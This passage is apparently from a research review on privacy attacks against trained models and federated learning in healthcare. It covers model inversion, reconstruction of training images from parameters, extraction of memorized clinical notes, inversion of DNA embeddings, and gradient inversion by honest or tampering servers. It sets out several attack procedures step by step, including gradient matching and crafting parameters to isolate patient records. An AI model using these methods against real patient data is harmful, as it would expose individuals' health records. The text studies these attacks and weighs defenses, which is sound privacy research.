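Smith and colleagues also scored the same reconstructions with a second evaluator they had trained to ignore faint patterns that people cannot see. For the undefended network under the original attack, the success rate fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. For a network trained to resist adversarial examples, it rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. They treat neither evaluator as correct, but a privacy score that depends this much on the evaluator is a poor basis for choosing a defense.

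### How both findings can hold

Ho and colleagues asked how many pictures in a given set really show the target, while Smith and colleagues asked whether a better attacker could have produced better pictures. The evaluator can be inaccurate and the attack weak at the same time. Suppose an attack yields 100 pictures, and the evaluator accepts 10 although only 3 resemble the target. With a better attack, the evaluator might accept 70 when only 20 resemble the target. The evaluator would have exaggerated the success both times, and the original test would still have missed most of the danger.

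Smith and colleagues' 69.2% success rate for negative label smoothing comes from the kind of evaluator that Ho and colleagues criticize, so some of those successes are probably false. Smith and colleagues also used FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network, to measure how far each reconstruction was from the nearest real photograph of the target, and the results suggest that the increase is at least partly real. For negative label smoothing, the best attack reduced this distance from 1.217 to 0.796, close to the undefended network's 0.806 under the original attack.

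On that evidence, negative label smoothing leaves people about as exposed to an adapted attack as they would be to the original attack with no defense. Gemini accepted about 30% of the original attack's reconstructions from an undefended ResNet-152, so the true success rate against negative label smoothing may be closer to 30% than to either 10.5% or 69.2%. Neither study tested this directly, though doing so would only require showing the adapted attack's pictures to people or to Gemini.

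A sound test would have to fix both problems. The tester should tune the attack separately for each defense, including its loss and step size, as a real attacker would. A model that was not trained on the private photographs should then judge the pictures, and people should check a sample. Random faces and pictures made without the target model would show how many matches occur by chance. The tester should also compare models of similar accuracy, since a less accurate model usually reveals less, and check how each one responds to photographs of people outside its training data.

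Smith and colleagues suggest resistance to adversarial examples as an additional warning sign, because it can be measured without running an inversion attack. Torp and colleagues' earlier formula predicted leakage almost perfectly from a model's accuracy on normal and slightly altered pictures, but it did much worse on 32 models it had not been fitted to. A new version, fitted to results from the adapted attacks and the second evaluator, explained about 74% of the variation in leakage among models not used in the fitting. That is accurate enough to raise suspicion about a defense, but not to certify that the defense works.

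### Who could carry out the attack

The strongest attacks need the model's parameters. Torp and colleagues call the attacker in these tests "idealized", while Struppek and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume white-box access because of hacks, leaks and dishonest cloud providers. In collaborative training, nobody has to steal the parameters, because every participating hospital has a copy that a single curious employee could use.

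The attacker also needs a generator that produces the right kind of picture. Good face generators are free to download, but for a hospital's scans he would have to find one or train it on similar scans. Jia and colleagues' X-ray attack used 10,000 other images from the same public collection as the private ones. An attack with a poorly matched generator, such as the one trained on works of art, has little success, at least when an independent judge counts the successes.

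Even when an attack succeeds, the attacker may not know it. Struppek and colleagues show three very different faces that one model assigned to the same person with near certainty, although none had that person's characteristic features. The attacker has no photograph of the target to compare them with, so he may identify the wrong person. This limits what he can do with the pictures, but it also puts people with no connection to the model at risk.

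Hospitals are least likely to meet the condition that each class represents one person. The face models in these experiments had 530 or 1,000 classes, one for each celebrity, and a model that a bank uses to recognize its customers' faces has the same structure. A diagnostic model usually has a few classes with many patients in each, so inverting it would only produce a blend of the patients in a class. But if only one patient in the training data had a rare disease, the typical scan for that class could closely resemble hers.

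## Can exact training records be recovered from a finished model?

Inverting a diagnostic model usually gives an attacker only a blend of patients. The attacker can recover the scan of a patient from a large class only if the model has memorized it. A model has memorized a record if it retains details of it that could not be inferred from the other records. For example, a language model trained on hospital notes may complete "atrial" with "fibrillation" because thousands of notes contain the phrase. If it completes a patient's name with her phone number, it has probably memorized the number.

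A model's owner can test for memorization by planting random sequences in the training data. Nothing else in the data could help the model predict a random sequence, so a model that reproduces one must have memorized it, as *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) explains.

### Solving for the training images

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) recovered dozens of actual training images from the parameters of two classifiers. One sorted small photographs into animals and vehicles, and the other sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Ordinary inversion of the same networks produced blurry pictures typical of each class.

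The method depends on what happens if training continues after the network has learned to classify every training image correctly. The network outputs one number, Φ, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Training can still lower the loss by pushing the outputs further from zero. Earlier researchers had proved that, for certain networks, the parameters then approach values that meet the mathematical conditions for the widest possible gap between the classes. The training images closest to the dividing line are "on the margin", and they alone determine the parameters θ:

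θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + λ₂y₂∇Φ(θ; x₂) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient, which measures how the output for that image changes as each parameter changes. The weight λᵢ is never negative and is zero for every image not on the margin. After a finite amount of training, the equation holds only approximately.

The attacker has the parameters and searches for images that satisfy the equation:

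1. He guesses an upper limit on the number of training images and creates twice as many random images, giving half of them each label.
2. He calculates the right side of the equation and measures how far it is from the real parameters.
3. He adjusts the images and their weights to reduce that distance, with penalties for negative weights and impossible pixel values. Haim and colleagues repeated this step 100,000 times.

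Each parameter gives the attacker one equation about the training data. The network for photographs had about 4.1 million parameters, and its 500 training images contained about 1.5 million pixel values, so the attacker had more equations than unknowns.

Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidate images per network. They compared these with the real training images and displayed the 45 best matches, 9% of the training set. The matches were noisy but clearly recognizable. A real attacker does not have the training images and so could not pick out the best candidates this way. An attacker could instead discard candidates with very small weights. This worked in a test with 20 points on a circle, where the researchers recovered all 20.

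The networks were also much simpler than the ones hospitals use. They sorted images into two classes, trained on 500 images for a million passes, and reached 78% accuracy on new photographs and 88% on new digits. The search was harder for convolutional networks, a standard type for images, and Haim and colleagues left those networks for later work.

### Wrong answers that also fit

Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution. Suppose a model multiplies two features by two parameters and adds the results. The gradient of its output is then the patient's record, and the parameters are a weighted sum of records, with the records of patients without fractures subtracted. If the parameters are 0.5 and −0.5 and each feature measures a distance from the average, two patients could have produced them, one with features (2, 0) who broke a bone and one with (0, 2) who did not, each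 with a weight of 0.25. A single fracture patient with features (1, −1) and a weight of 0.5 would produce the same parameters.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, proved that the parameters of all two-layer linear networks determine only the weighted total of the training records. They also proved that, under some assumptions about the data, the parameters of a sufficiently wide network determine each margin record exactly if the hidden units raise their inputs to the third power or higher.

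Haim's networks used a different unit, ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues showed in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that, for two-layer ReLU networks, merging two records into one or splitting one into two often still satisfies the equation. Some false solutions lie arbitrarily far from the real data if the training records do not vary in every direction, as with the many digit images that are black around the edges.

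The attack needs outside knowledge, such as the range of possible pixel values. When Refael and colleagues added 5 to every pixel before training without telling the attacker, the reconstructions failed entirely. They suggest a secret shift as a defense, but acknowledge that an attacker might be able to infer it from the model.

Later work has extended the attack to more realistic models. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) covers networks with many classes and other loss functions, and another extension covers models that adapt an existing network to new data. However, *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that all of these attacks are limited to at most a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple networks.

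*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that training data can be approximately recovered with high probability from a simple kind of network if it is wide enough. The proof assumes the attacker also knows the network's parameters at the start of training. An outsider may not have these, but in federated learning the server sends them to every hospital.

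### An attacker who knows every record but one

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has the trained model, the training procedure and every training record except one. For simple models, this attacker can calculate the missing record exactly.

Suppose a hospital uses linear regression to predict a patient's length of stay from a blood marker. It fits the model to three patients, and the best formula is 1 + 0.5 × marker.

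| Patient | Marker | Days in hospital | Predicted days | Error | Error × marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With the best formula, each of the last two columns adds up to zero. An attacker who knows the formula and the records of A and B can calculate that C's error is 0.5 and that C's error times marker is 1.5. C's marker is therefore 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. The formula predicts 2.5 days for that marker, so C stayed for 2.

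Balle and colleagues proved that the same approach works for a family of models that includes logistic regression, whether or not the model overfits. An attacker who has every other patient's record can therefore recover the remaining one even from a dosing formula, which cannot store any individual record. But the attacker needs precise parameters. Rounding to four decimal places, as in the published warfarin formula, would probably obscure one patient's contribution among thousands.

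Neural networks have no such exact solution, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the unknown image. The attacker adds a substitute image to the records he knows, trains a model on them, and repeats this with thousands of different substitutes. The second network learns to reconstruct each substitute from the parameters of the model trained on it. The attacker then applies this network to the real model.

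The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 target images each from collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, training a separate model for each target. The table shows the average squared difference per pixel between a target and its reconstruction. For comparison, the first row shows the difference between the target and the closest image the attacker already had.

| Method | Digits | Photographs |
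|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Attack with the model's parameters | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack with only the model's raw scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attack without knowing the initial parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

These models barely overfitted. The digit models were less than one percentage point more accurate on their training images than on new ones, so a model with a small gap may still have memorized some of its training data.

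The attack failed when the attacker did not know the model's initial parameters. Training 5 million models from different starting points did not help. As with Tansley and colleagues' attack, participants in federated learning have the information the attacker needs.

Balle and colleagues chose an attacker who knows every training record but one, because a defense that stops this attacker also stops anyone who knows less. Differential privacy assumes the same attacker, so researchers can compare its guarantee directly with test results. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) still uses this setting for reconstruction. However, no hospital in a network would know that many patient records, so a model that fails the test may still be safe from any attacker it is likely to face.

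Balle and colleagues also show that an attacker who can reconstruct a record accurately can infer membership, by checking which of two candidates is closer to the reconstruction. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that membership inference can also make reconstruction possible. The attacker tests possible records for membership and keeps the ones that pass. With 1,000 training records, the test must wrongly accept fewer than about one record in a million. The proof lets the attacker choose the kind of data the model learns from, so it describes a worst case.

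### What language models repeat

A language model may write out its training records, so an attacker can get them without solving equations. In the usual test, researchers give the model the beginning of a training document and check whether it continues the text word for word. To do this with a patient record, an attacker would already have to know part of the patient's history.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested models adapted to diagnose diseases from real clinical data. Across 10,000 patient training samples, the models reproduced more than 3,000 pieces of protected health information, the legal term in the United States for health data linked to a person. One sample can contain several such pieces, so the number of patients exposed may be smaller. For passages of 30 tokens (words or parts of words), the memorization rate was about 5%.

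Some of the text that models repeat is harmless. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) gave an attacker basic information about a patient's hospital visit and examined what a model reproduced from the notes. Of the memorized tokens, 36% were template text, such as the standard wording of a form.

A model can also reproduce a training passage it has not memorized if the passage is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore counts a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold set by similar text the model never saw. Counts of reproduced text that lack this comparison, including the medical ones, may overstate memorization.

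*Position* (2025), an essay on privacy in language models, argues that researchers have exaggerated the danger of verbatim repetition. Developers usually train large models on vast public collections and go through them only a few times, and text typically has to appear repeatedly in the training data to be extracted exactly. The argument is convincing for a general-purpose model's original training data, but less so for a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes, because that dataset is much smaller and contains a lot of repetition.

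### Recovering DNA from embeddings

Institutions sometimes exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates to summarize records, instead of raw data. A hospital could run patients' DNA through a public model and send a partner the embeddings, labeled with each patient's diagnosis, to train a classifier. An attacker who intercepts the embeddings can try to work out the DNA. The patients are at risk even though the public model never trained on their records, because the embeddings are calculated directly from their DNA.

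*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) tested three public DNA models: Evo 2, Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) and DNABERT-2. Each model produces a list of numbers for every token in a DNA sequence, and the study averaged these lists into a single embedding. The average keeps some information about the order of the letters, because each token's numbers also depend on its neighbors. The embedding is also large enough to hold the sequence, since 25 DNA letters contain at most 50 bits of information and even the shortest embedding has 768 numbers.

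For each DNA model, the attacker trained a decoder, a network that turns an embedding back into letters, on millions of short stretches of the public human reference genome. Kreuer and colleagues tested it on 50,000 new stretches at each of 14 lengths, from 10 to 100 letters. They scored similarity by counting the single-letter changes, insertions and deletions needed to correct each reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and random letters score between 0.34 and 0.44.

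They also tested whether an attacker who had the DNA of a panel of 1,000 people could identify which of them a set of embeddings came from. The attacker received embeddings of 25-letter stretches of DNA that contained common genetic differences. The last two columns show how many places in the genome he needed in order to name the right person 99% of the time.

| Model | Similarity, 10 letters | Similarity, 100 letters | Places needed, locations known | Places needed, locations unknown |
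|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 32 | 64 |
| NTv2 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 32 | 128 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 256 | Not reached |

Evo 2's score for 10 letters is an exception. At 15 and 20 letters, its reconstructions were almost perfect. If the stretches came from random places instead, the attacker needed 512 of them for Evo 2 or NTv2 and 4,096 for DNABERT-2, even knowing their locations.

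DNABERT-2 resisted inversion best, but an attacker who knew the locations could still identify people from its embeddings by combining small clues from many places. Its advantage also depends on which layer supplies the embedding, since earlier layers were easier to invert. Kreuer and colleagues did not isolate the reason for its resistance. The decoders for the other two models were still improving when training stopped, so an attacker who trained them longer could probably do better.

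The attacker must already have a person's DNA to find her in the panel. He may still learn something new, because the embeddings are labeled. If the labels are diagnoses, finding her reveals hers.

### What raises the risk

Records are easier to recover from a model's parameters when the dataset is small. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) extended Haim's attack to different optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method, Adam is a widely used alternative, and Muon is newer. The table shows the average similarity of the 30 best reconstructions of photographs, on a scale where 1 is identical and anything above 0.4 is recognizable.

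| Training images | SGD | Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

SGD and Muon probably score lower in the 50-image row because the best 30 images make up most of that set. Models trained with Adam resisted this attack throughout because Adam's equation reveals much less about the training images, but Habani and colleagues do not claim that Adam guarantees privacy.

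The size of the dataset hardly matters to Balle's attacker, who already knows the other training records. His reconstructions improved slightly when the number of photographs he knew rose from 5,000 to 50,000. Large datasets protect people mainly because attackers do not know the other records.

Model size also affects how much training data can be recovered. When Habani and colleagues reduced each hidden layer from 1,000 units to 100, the score for the network trained with Muon on 500 images fell from 0.61 to 0.18. The smaller network has only about 320,000 parameters, too few to determine the 1.5 million pixel values in the training set. Language models also repeat more of their training data as they get larger, according to research summarized in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

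The same research shows that repetition in the data increases memorization. Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so a single patient's details can appear many times. In the study of clinical notes, 37.5% of the memorized passages that were both patient-specific and clinically revealing appeared in several of that patient's notes. Removing duplicate patients would not eliminate this repetition.

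Unusual records are at risk for a different reason. If only one patient has a certain combination of symptoms, a model cannot learn it from anyone else. Habani and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that accurate models may have to memorize such cases. The attacks on classifiers could recover only images on or near the margin, which are the hardest for the network to separate from the other class.

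The evidence is mixed on whether longer training makes records easier to recover. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks that trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues found that longer training leaves more room for false solutions if the attacker knows nothing about the data. Balle's attack became slightly less accurate when the models trained for more than twice as long. The Muon optimizer needed about 10,000 training steps to reach a loss that took SGD a million, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to the risk.

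## What can be reconstructed from the updates sent during federated learning?

A single hospital's update may come from a few patients and one training step, so it gives the server much more direct evidence about those patients than the finished model would. An attacker with only the finished model must work back through a long training process that mixed many institutions' records.

### Dividing one gradient by another

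A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and then adds a bias, a parameter that does not multiply any input. With two inputs, its total is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A small change in the bias b changes the total by the same amount, and an equal change in the weight w₁ changes it by x₁ times as much. The gradient for w₁ is therefore x₁ times the gradient for b, so dividing the gradient for w₁ by the gradient for b gives x₁.

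Suppose a patient's record is (0.2, 0.7) and the bias gradient is 0.5. The weight gradients are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The hospital sends all three numbers, and the server recovers the record by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient: 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. The attack on the linear regression model ended with the same division.

The division fails when a second patient contributes to the update:

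| Record | Bias gradient | Weight gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0.5 | (0.10, 0.35) |
| (0.6, 0.1) | −0.3 | (−0.18, −0.03) |
| Sum | 0.2 | (−0.08, 0.32) |

Dividing the sums gives (−0.4, 1.6), which matches neither record. It equals 2.5 times the first record minus 1.5 times the second, and the server does not have either multiplier. Hospitals usually send the average instead of the sum, but this halves every number and so does not change the result.

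A ReLU neuron replaces a negative total with zero, so any record that gives it a negative total adds nothing to its gradient. If only one patient in a large batch gives a neuron a positive total, dividing the gradient of that neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias returns that patient's record exactly.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping et al., 2020) proved that when the gradient comes from one record, dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient can recover the input to any fully connected layer. In such a layer, every neuron receives every input. If the network has only fully connected layers, the attacker can recover the record itself. Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, so the division recovers only the features that the earlier layers calculated.

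*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the last layer's gradients usually also reveal the label. With the usual loss, the bias gradient for each possible answer equals the model's probability for that answer, minus 1 if the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second is correct. The bias gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, and the negative value marks the patient's diagnosis. An update computed from one patient's scan can therefore expose the diagnosis even if the server cannot reconstruct the scan.

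### Inventing data until the updates agree

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced gradient matching, which does not depend on finding a convenient neuron:

1. The attacker invents a record filled with random numbers and gives it a random label.
2. He runs it through the current model, which he already has, and calculates the gradient that it would produce.
3. He measures the squared distance between that gradient and the one the hospital sent.
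4. He adjusts the invented record and label to reduce the distance, leaving the model's parameters alone.
5. He repeats steps 2 to 4 until the two gradients agree.

The toy bone model shows how an attacker can reconstruct a patient's data from a gradient. Its parameter was 0.25, and a patient with a marker of 2 who broke a bone produced a gradient of −2. A patient without a fracture cannot produce a negative gradient in this model, so the attacker knows the label is 1. He then guesses the marker. A marker of 1 gives −1.5, a marker of 1.5 gives −1.875, which is closer, and a marker of 2 gives −2, which matches the patient's gradient.

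A matching gradient does not always identify the record. If the hospital had sent −1.5, a marker of 1 and a marker of 3 would both have matched. A real network gives the attacker many more numbers to match, but different records can still produce nearly the same gradient.

Zhu and colleagues recovered handwritten digits, small photographs and faces almost identical to the originals. They also recovered most of the wording of three sentences from a language model's gradients within 30 rounds of adjustment. But they had made the image network easier to attack by replacing its ReLU units with a smoother function and moving its filters one pixel at a time. Its parameters were also random, as they are at the start of training.

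Geiping and colleagues extended the attack to trained networks with ordinary ReLU units. A trained model makes small errors, so its gradients are short, and their length mostly reflects how far training has progressed. They therefore compared only the directions of the two gradients, and penalized large differences between neighboring pixels to make the result look more like a photograph.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely a reconstruction matches the original, and ten more points mean a squared error ten times smaller. On a trained network, the average PSNR for 100 small photographs rose from 6.9 with the earlier method to 14.0 with the newer one. With larger photographs, the risk varied widely: a picture of two fish was clearly recognizable, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. When a gradient averaged 100 photographs, several were still recoverable, so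 a large batch does not protect everyone in it.

### What makes matching harder

Each additional patient in a batch adds a whole record to reconstruct, but the update stays the same size. Records with the same label are particularly hard to separate. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) measured how closely the gradient of one image aligned with the gradient of a batch. The alignment increased as more images in the batch shared a label, so an invented image could match the batch's gradient fairly well without matching any one patient's image. When a diagnostic model has two or three classes, any sizable batch will include many patients with the same label.

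If a hospital trains for several steps before sending an update, the server does not receive the individual gradients. When a parameter moves from 0.25 to 0.45 over 20 steps, for example, the server receives only the total change of 0.20. It can estimate an average gradient by dividing the change by the number of steps and the step size. A better method is to simulate the hospital's training on invented data and compare the resulting parameters with the hospital's. This requires the hospital's step size, batch size and number of passes through the data. Members of a consortium usually agree on these settings in advance, so the server would probably have them.

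Higher resolution gives the attacker more to reconstruct, since a 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values and a 224-by-224 one has 150,528. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that a network called SwinV2-T exposed small images but resisted gradient inversion at the larger size. They had also changed the network's first layers to suit the small images, so resolution may not be the only cause of the difference.

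Batch normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through a network, can help either the attacker or the defender. In training mode, they use the mean and variance of the hospital's current batch. The gradient then depends on the images in a more complicated way, and one version of ResNet-18, a common image network, resisted the attack. In inference mode, the layers use stored averages, and the same network became vulnerable. Another version, with the same layers in a different order, was vulnerable even in training mode.

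The stored averages can also leak information. After each step, the new average is usually 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's mean. If the server sent out an average of 2.0 and the hospital returned 2.1, the hospital's batch had a mean of 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. Valadi and colleagues used such figures to improve their reconstructions, though the calculation is exact only after a single local step.

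### Matching against modern networks

Valadi and colleagues tested whether gradient matching still works on the kinds of network people use now. They attacked five networks that classify photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. In their setup, the server follows the protocol and sees each participant's update. They gave it favorable conditions, with one image per update, a known label and a single training step.

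Of the networks attacked, only Swin-T exposed recognizable structure, with rough shapes and colors. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T revealed faint overall color, while MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 produced little but noise. Swin-T's reconstruction also became noise when the update covered two images instead of one. Three object-detection networks resisted the attack when trained in the usual way.

A failed attack may mean only that the attacker searched badly, so Valadi and colleagues ran a test that needs no search. They moved in small steps from random noise to the true image and checked at intervals whether a step toward the image improved the match more than random steps of the same size. For one object detector in training mode, at least one of ten random steps did better 97% of the time, so an attacker who starts from noise has no reliable signal to follow in that case. The test worked for small images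 and object detectors, but it did not separate vulnerable networks from resistant ones at 224 by 224 pixels.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction by gradient matching is unlikely to succeed against modern image networks in their usual configurations. They based this on one target image per setting, which they chose because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. They also excluded attacks that use outside knowledge of what the images look like, arguing that a server in a privacy-sensitive network may not have it. But an attacker can often get public scans that resemble private ones, as researchers did for the X-ray inversion described earlier.

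Valadi and colleagues warn against applying their reassuring conclusion to hospitals' medical imaging systems, which often use small convolutional networks, low-resolution images and the vulnerable order of normalization layers.

### Exact recovery by a server that only watches

*SPEAR++* (2025) describes an attack that separates the records mixed together in an update instead of guessing them. The weight gradients of a fully connected layer form a matrix that is the product of two others, one containing the patients' records and the other containing each patient's bias gradient at each neuron. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, but ReLU makes about half of the entries in the true bias-gradient matrix zero, so the attacker looks for the pair whose bias-gradient matrix has the most zeros.

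The experiments used 32-by-32-pixel color photographs and networks with three hidden layers. The table gives the share of batches that the attack recovered almost perfectly.

| Neurons per layer | Images in the update | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

With a different search method, the last figure was 77%. Local training offered little protection. When a participant made 15 passes over 150 images in batches of 30, the attack still succeeded for 92% of updates, although the researchers counted less exact reconstructions as successes in that test.

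The attack works only if the number of records covered by the update exceeds neither the number of neurons in the layer nor the number of features in each record. The feature limit is easy to meet for images, which have thousands of pixels, but hard to meet for tables. If a hospital records 18 features for each patient, the attack cannot separate the records in an update that covers more than 18 patients.

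Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, report the strongest results so far for a server that follows the protocol. From one gradient of an honestly trained network, they recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128, together with the labels. They could also confirm each recovery without seeing the originals.

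One reconstruction method borrows from a code for sending data over unreliable connections. The sender transmits sums of pieces of a message. The receiver finds a sum that contains only one piece and subtracts that piece from the other sums that include it, which reveals more single pieces. Training records mixed together in a gradient can be separated in the same way.

These results do not directly contradict those of Valadi and colleagues, who left out exact methods partly because most of them need a server that alters the model. SPEAR++ and the peeling attack do not, so a network that resists gradient matching may still be open to other attacks from a server that only observes the updates. But exact methods exploit particular layers, and success on one type of network does not carry over to all others.

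### Why altering the model reveals more

A server that only observes the updates relies on chance for some neurons to respond to few enough records, but one that departs from the protocol can create such neurons by choosing the parameters.

In the earlier example, suppose the server gives two neurons the same weights, (1, 1), but different biases, −0.8 and −0.6. The first record's inputs sum to 0.9, so it activates both neurons. The second record's inputs sum to 0.7, so it activates only the second neuron. Dividing the first neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient therefore gives the first record, (0.2, 0.7). The server then subtracts the first neuron's gradients from the second's, which leaves a bias gradient of −0.3 and weight gradients of (−0.18, −0.03). Dividing again gives the second record, (0.6, 0.1). The subtraction works if each record has the same bias gradient at both neurons,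 which the server can arrange through the parameters of later layers.

With 1,000 neurons, the server can sort a hospital's patients into hundreds of narrow groups at once. In the next round, it can subdivide any group that still holds more than one patient.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a way for the server to check whether it has recovered a real record. An earlier attack of this type could not tell a real record from a mixture of two, which matters for tables because a wrong row of numbers can look as plausible as a right one. Their attack changes the later layers between rounds, which changes how much each record contributes to the gradient. The gradient of a group with one record then changes only in length, while the gradient of a group with two also changes direction because the mixture changes.

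The attack was tested on 2,048 census records of people in California, using a network with three fully connected layers. In each round, the participant calculated one gradient from all of its data. The server recovered every record, including each person's income, in 11 rounds and certified them all as correct in the twelfth. The earlier attack took 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records, but it had also produced about 430 false ones that the attacker could not tell apart from the correct ones.

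Local training weakened the new attack but did not stop it. With 1,024 records and 30 rounds, it recovered about 804 records when the participant made one pass over the data in batches of 512. With five passes in batches of 128, it recovered about 259, a quarter of the people in the dataset. Local training also caused some reconstructions to be false despite the check, usually fewer than one in five.

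*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs images, including medical ones, from the updates. Many earlier attacks inserted an extra layer at the start of the network, which participants would probably notice. ARES keeps the agreed architecture and changes only the parameters. The server uses the division to recover the features entering a fully connected layer deeper in the network. It then searches for an image that would produce those features and is made of as few simple patterns as possible. Most photographs can be described with few such patterns, which is also why image files compress well.

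The table compares ARES with the best passive attack in the study. The figures are average PSNR, so a higher number means the reconstruction is closer to the original.

| Images | Images in the update | Best attack that only watches | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 32 | 15.3 | 120.9 |
| Skin lesions | 64 | 22.2 | 70.0 |
| Skin lesions | 256 | Failed | 37.7 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 32 | 17.7 | 106.6 |
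| Lung and colon tissue | 64 | 16.1 | 67.4 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 256 | Failed | 33.1 |

The gap between the columns is more informative than the absolute values. Gong and colleagues convert a squared error of 0.25 to a PSNR of 54, which is correct only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. But they also assume that networks receive inputs rescaled to a much smaller range. If they used the larger range for the whole table, the scores would overstate the quality of the reconstructed images. The networks were also small, with four layers.

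Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, did not stop a version of the ARES attack. In that version, the server sent different parameters to each of ten participants, which kept their contributions separable in the sum.

Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should expect a server to behave like this. *TIGER* (2026), which presents an attack on language-model gradients, assumes that the server only observes, since participants who audit the model may detect tampering. Gong and colleagues reply that participants depend on the server for the model and cannot see what it does internally. They add that an intruder who briefly gained control of the server could carry out the attack.

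In both the attack by Diana and colleagues and ARES, many neurons in one layer share identical weights. A hospital could check for that pattern with a few lines of code, and could also notice that the model had suddenly stopped making useful predictions. Neither check happens automatically, and an attacker who expected them could try to disguise the parameters.

The same question arises for the MedGemma project. Valadi and colleagues mention an attack on updates that contain only add-on parameters, but it also requires the server to tamper with the model.

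### Changing the update before sending it

A hospital can try to protect its patients by degrading the update it sends. Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on a network that classifies small photographs, and judged each by whether the reconstructions were still recognizable.

| Change to the gradient | Model's accuracy | Stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Random noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
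| Random noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| Rounding to 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | No |
| Rounding to 8-bit numbers | 53.7% | Yes |

In these tests, the changes that stopped the attack also made the model much less accurate. Zhu and colleagues had more success with pruning, which sets the smallest gradient values to zero. Pruning more than 20% of the values stopped their attack.

That result applies to an early attack. ARES produced better images than the strongest earlier attack against both pruning and rounding, though quality fell as either was applied more heavily. Gong and colleagues also tested a defense that alters the training images, for example by rotating them, to make them harder to recover. ARES recovered the altered images almost perfectly, and a rotated medical scan still contains the patient's information.

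More recent defenses try to lose less accuracy. In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) add noise only at right angles to the true gradient. If the gradient is (3, 4), the noise is a multiple of (−4, 3), so the update sent might be (−1, 7). For a small enough step, this noise neither raises nor lowers the loss, so training still moves in a useful direction. They report a better balance of accuracy and protection than earlier defenses on several datasets, including chest X-rays.

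Ren and Zhang also prove a lower bound on reconstruction error that grows with the change to the gradient. But the proof assumes an attacker who looks for a record that fits the altered gradient exactly. An attacker who knew about the defense could instead look for realistic scans whose gradients lie at the expected angle to the update. Ren and Zhang note that many existing defenses struggle against attackers who adapt.

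In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) have each hospital keep a list of numbers and the last part of its model secret. A second network turns the list into the parameters for the rest of the model, and the hospital sends only the second network's parameters. Gradient matching requires the server to run the hospital's model on invented data, which is difficult without the secret list. Guo and colleagues report accuracy close to that of ordinary federated averaging.

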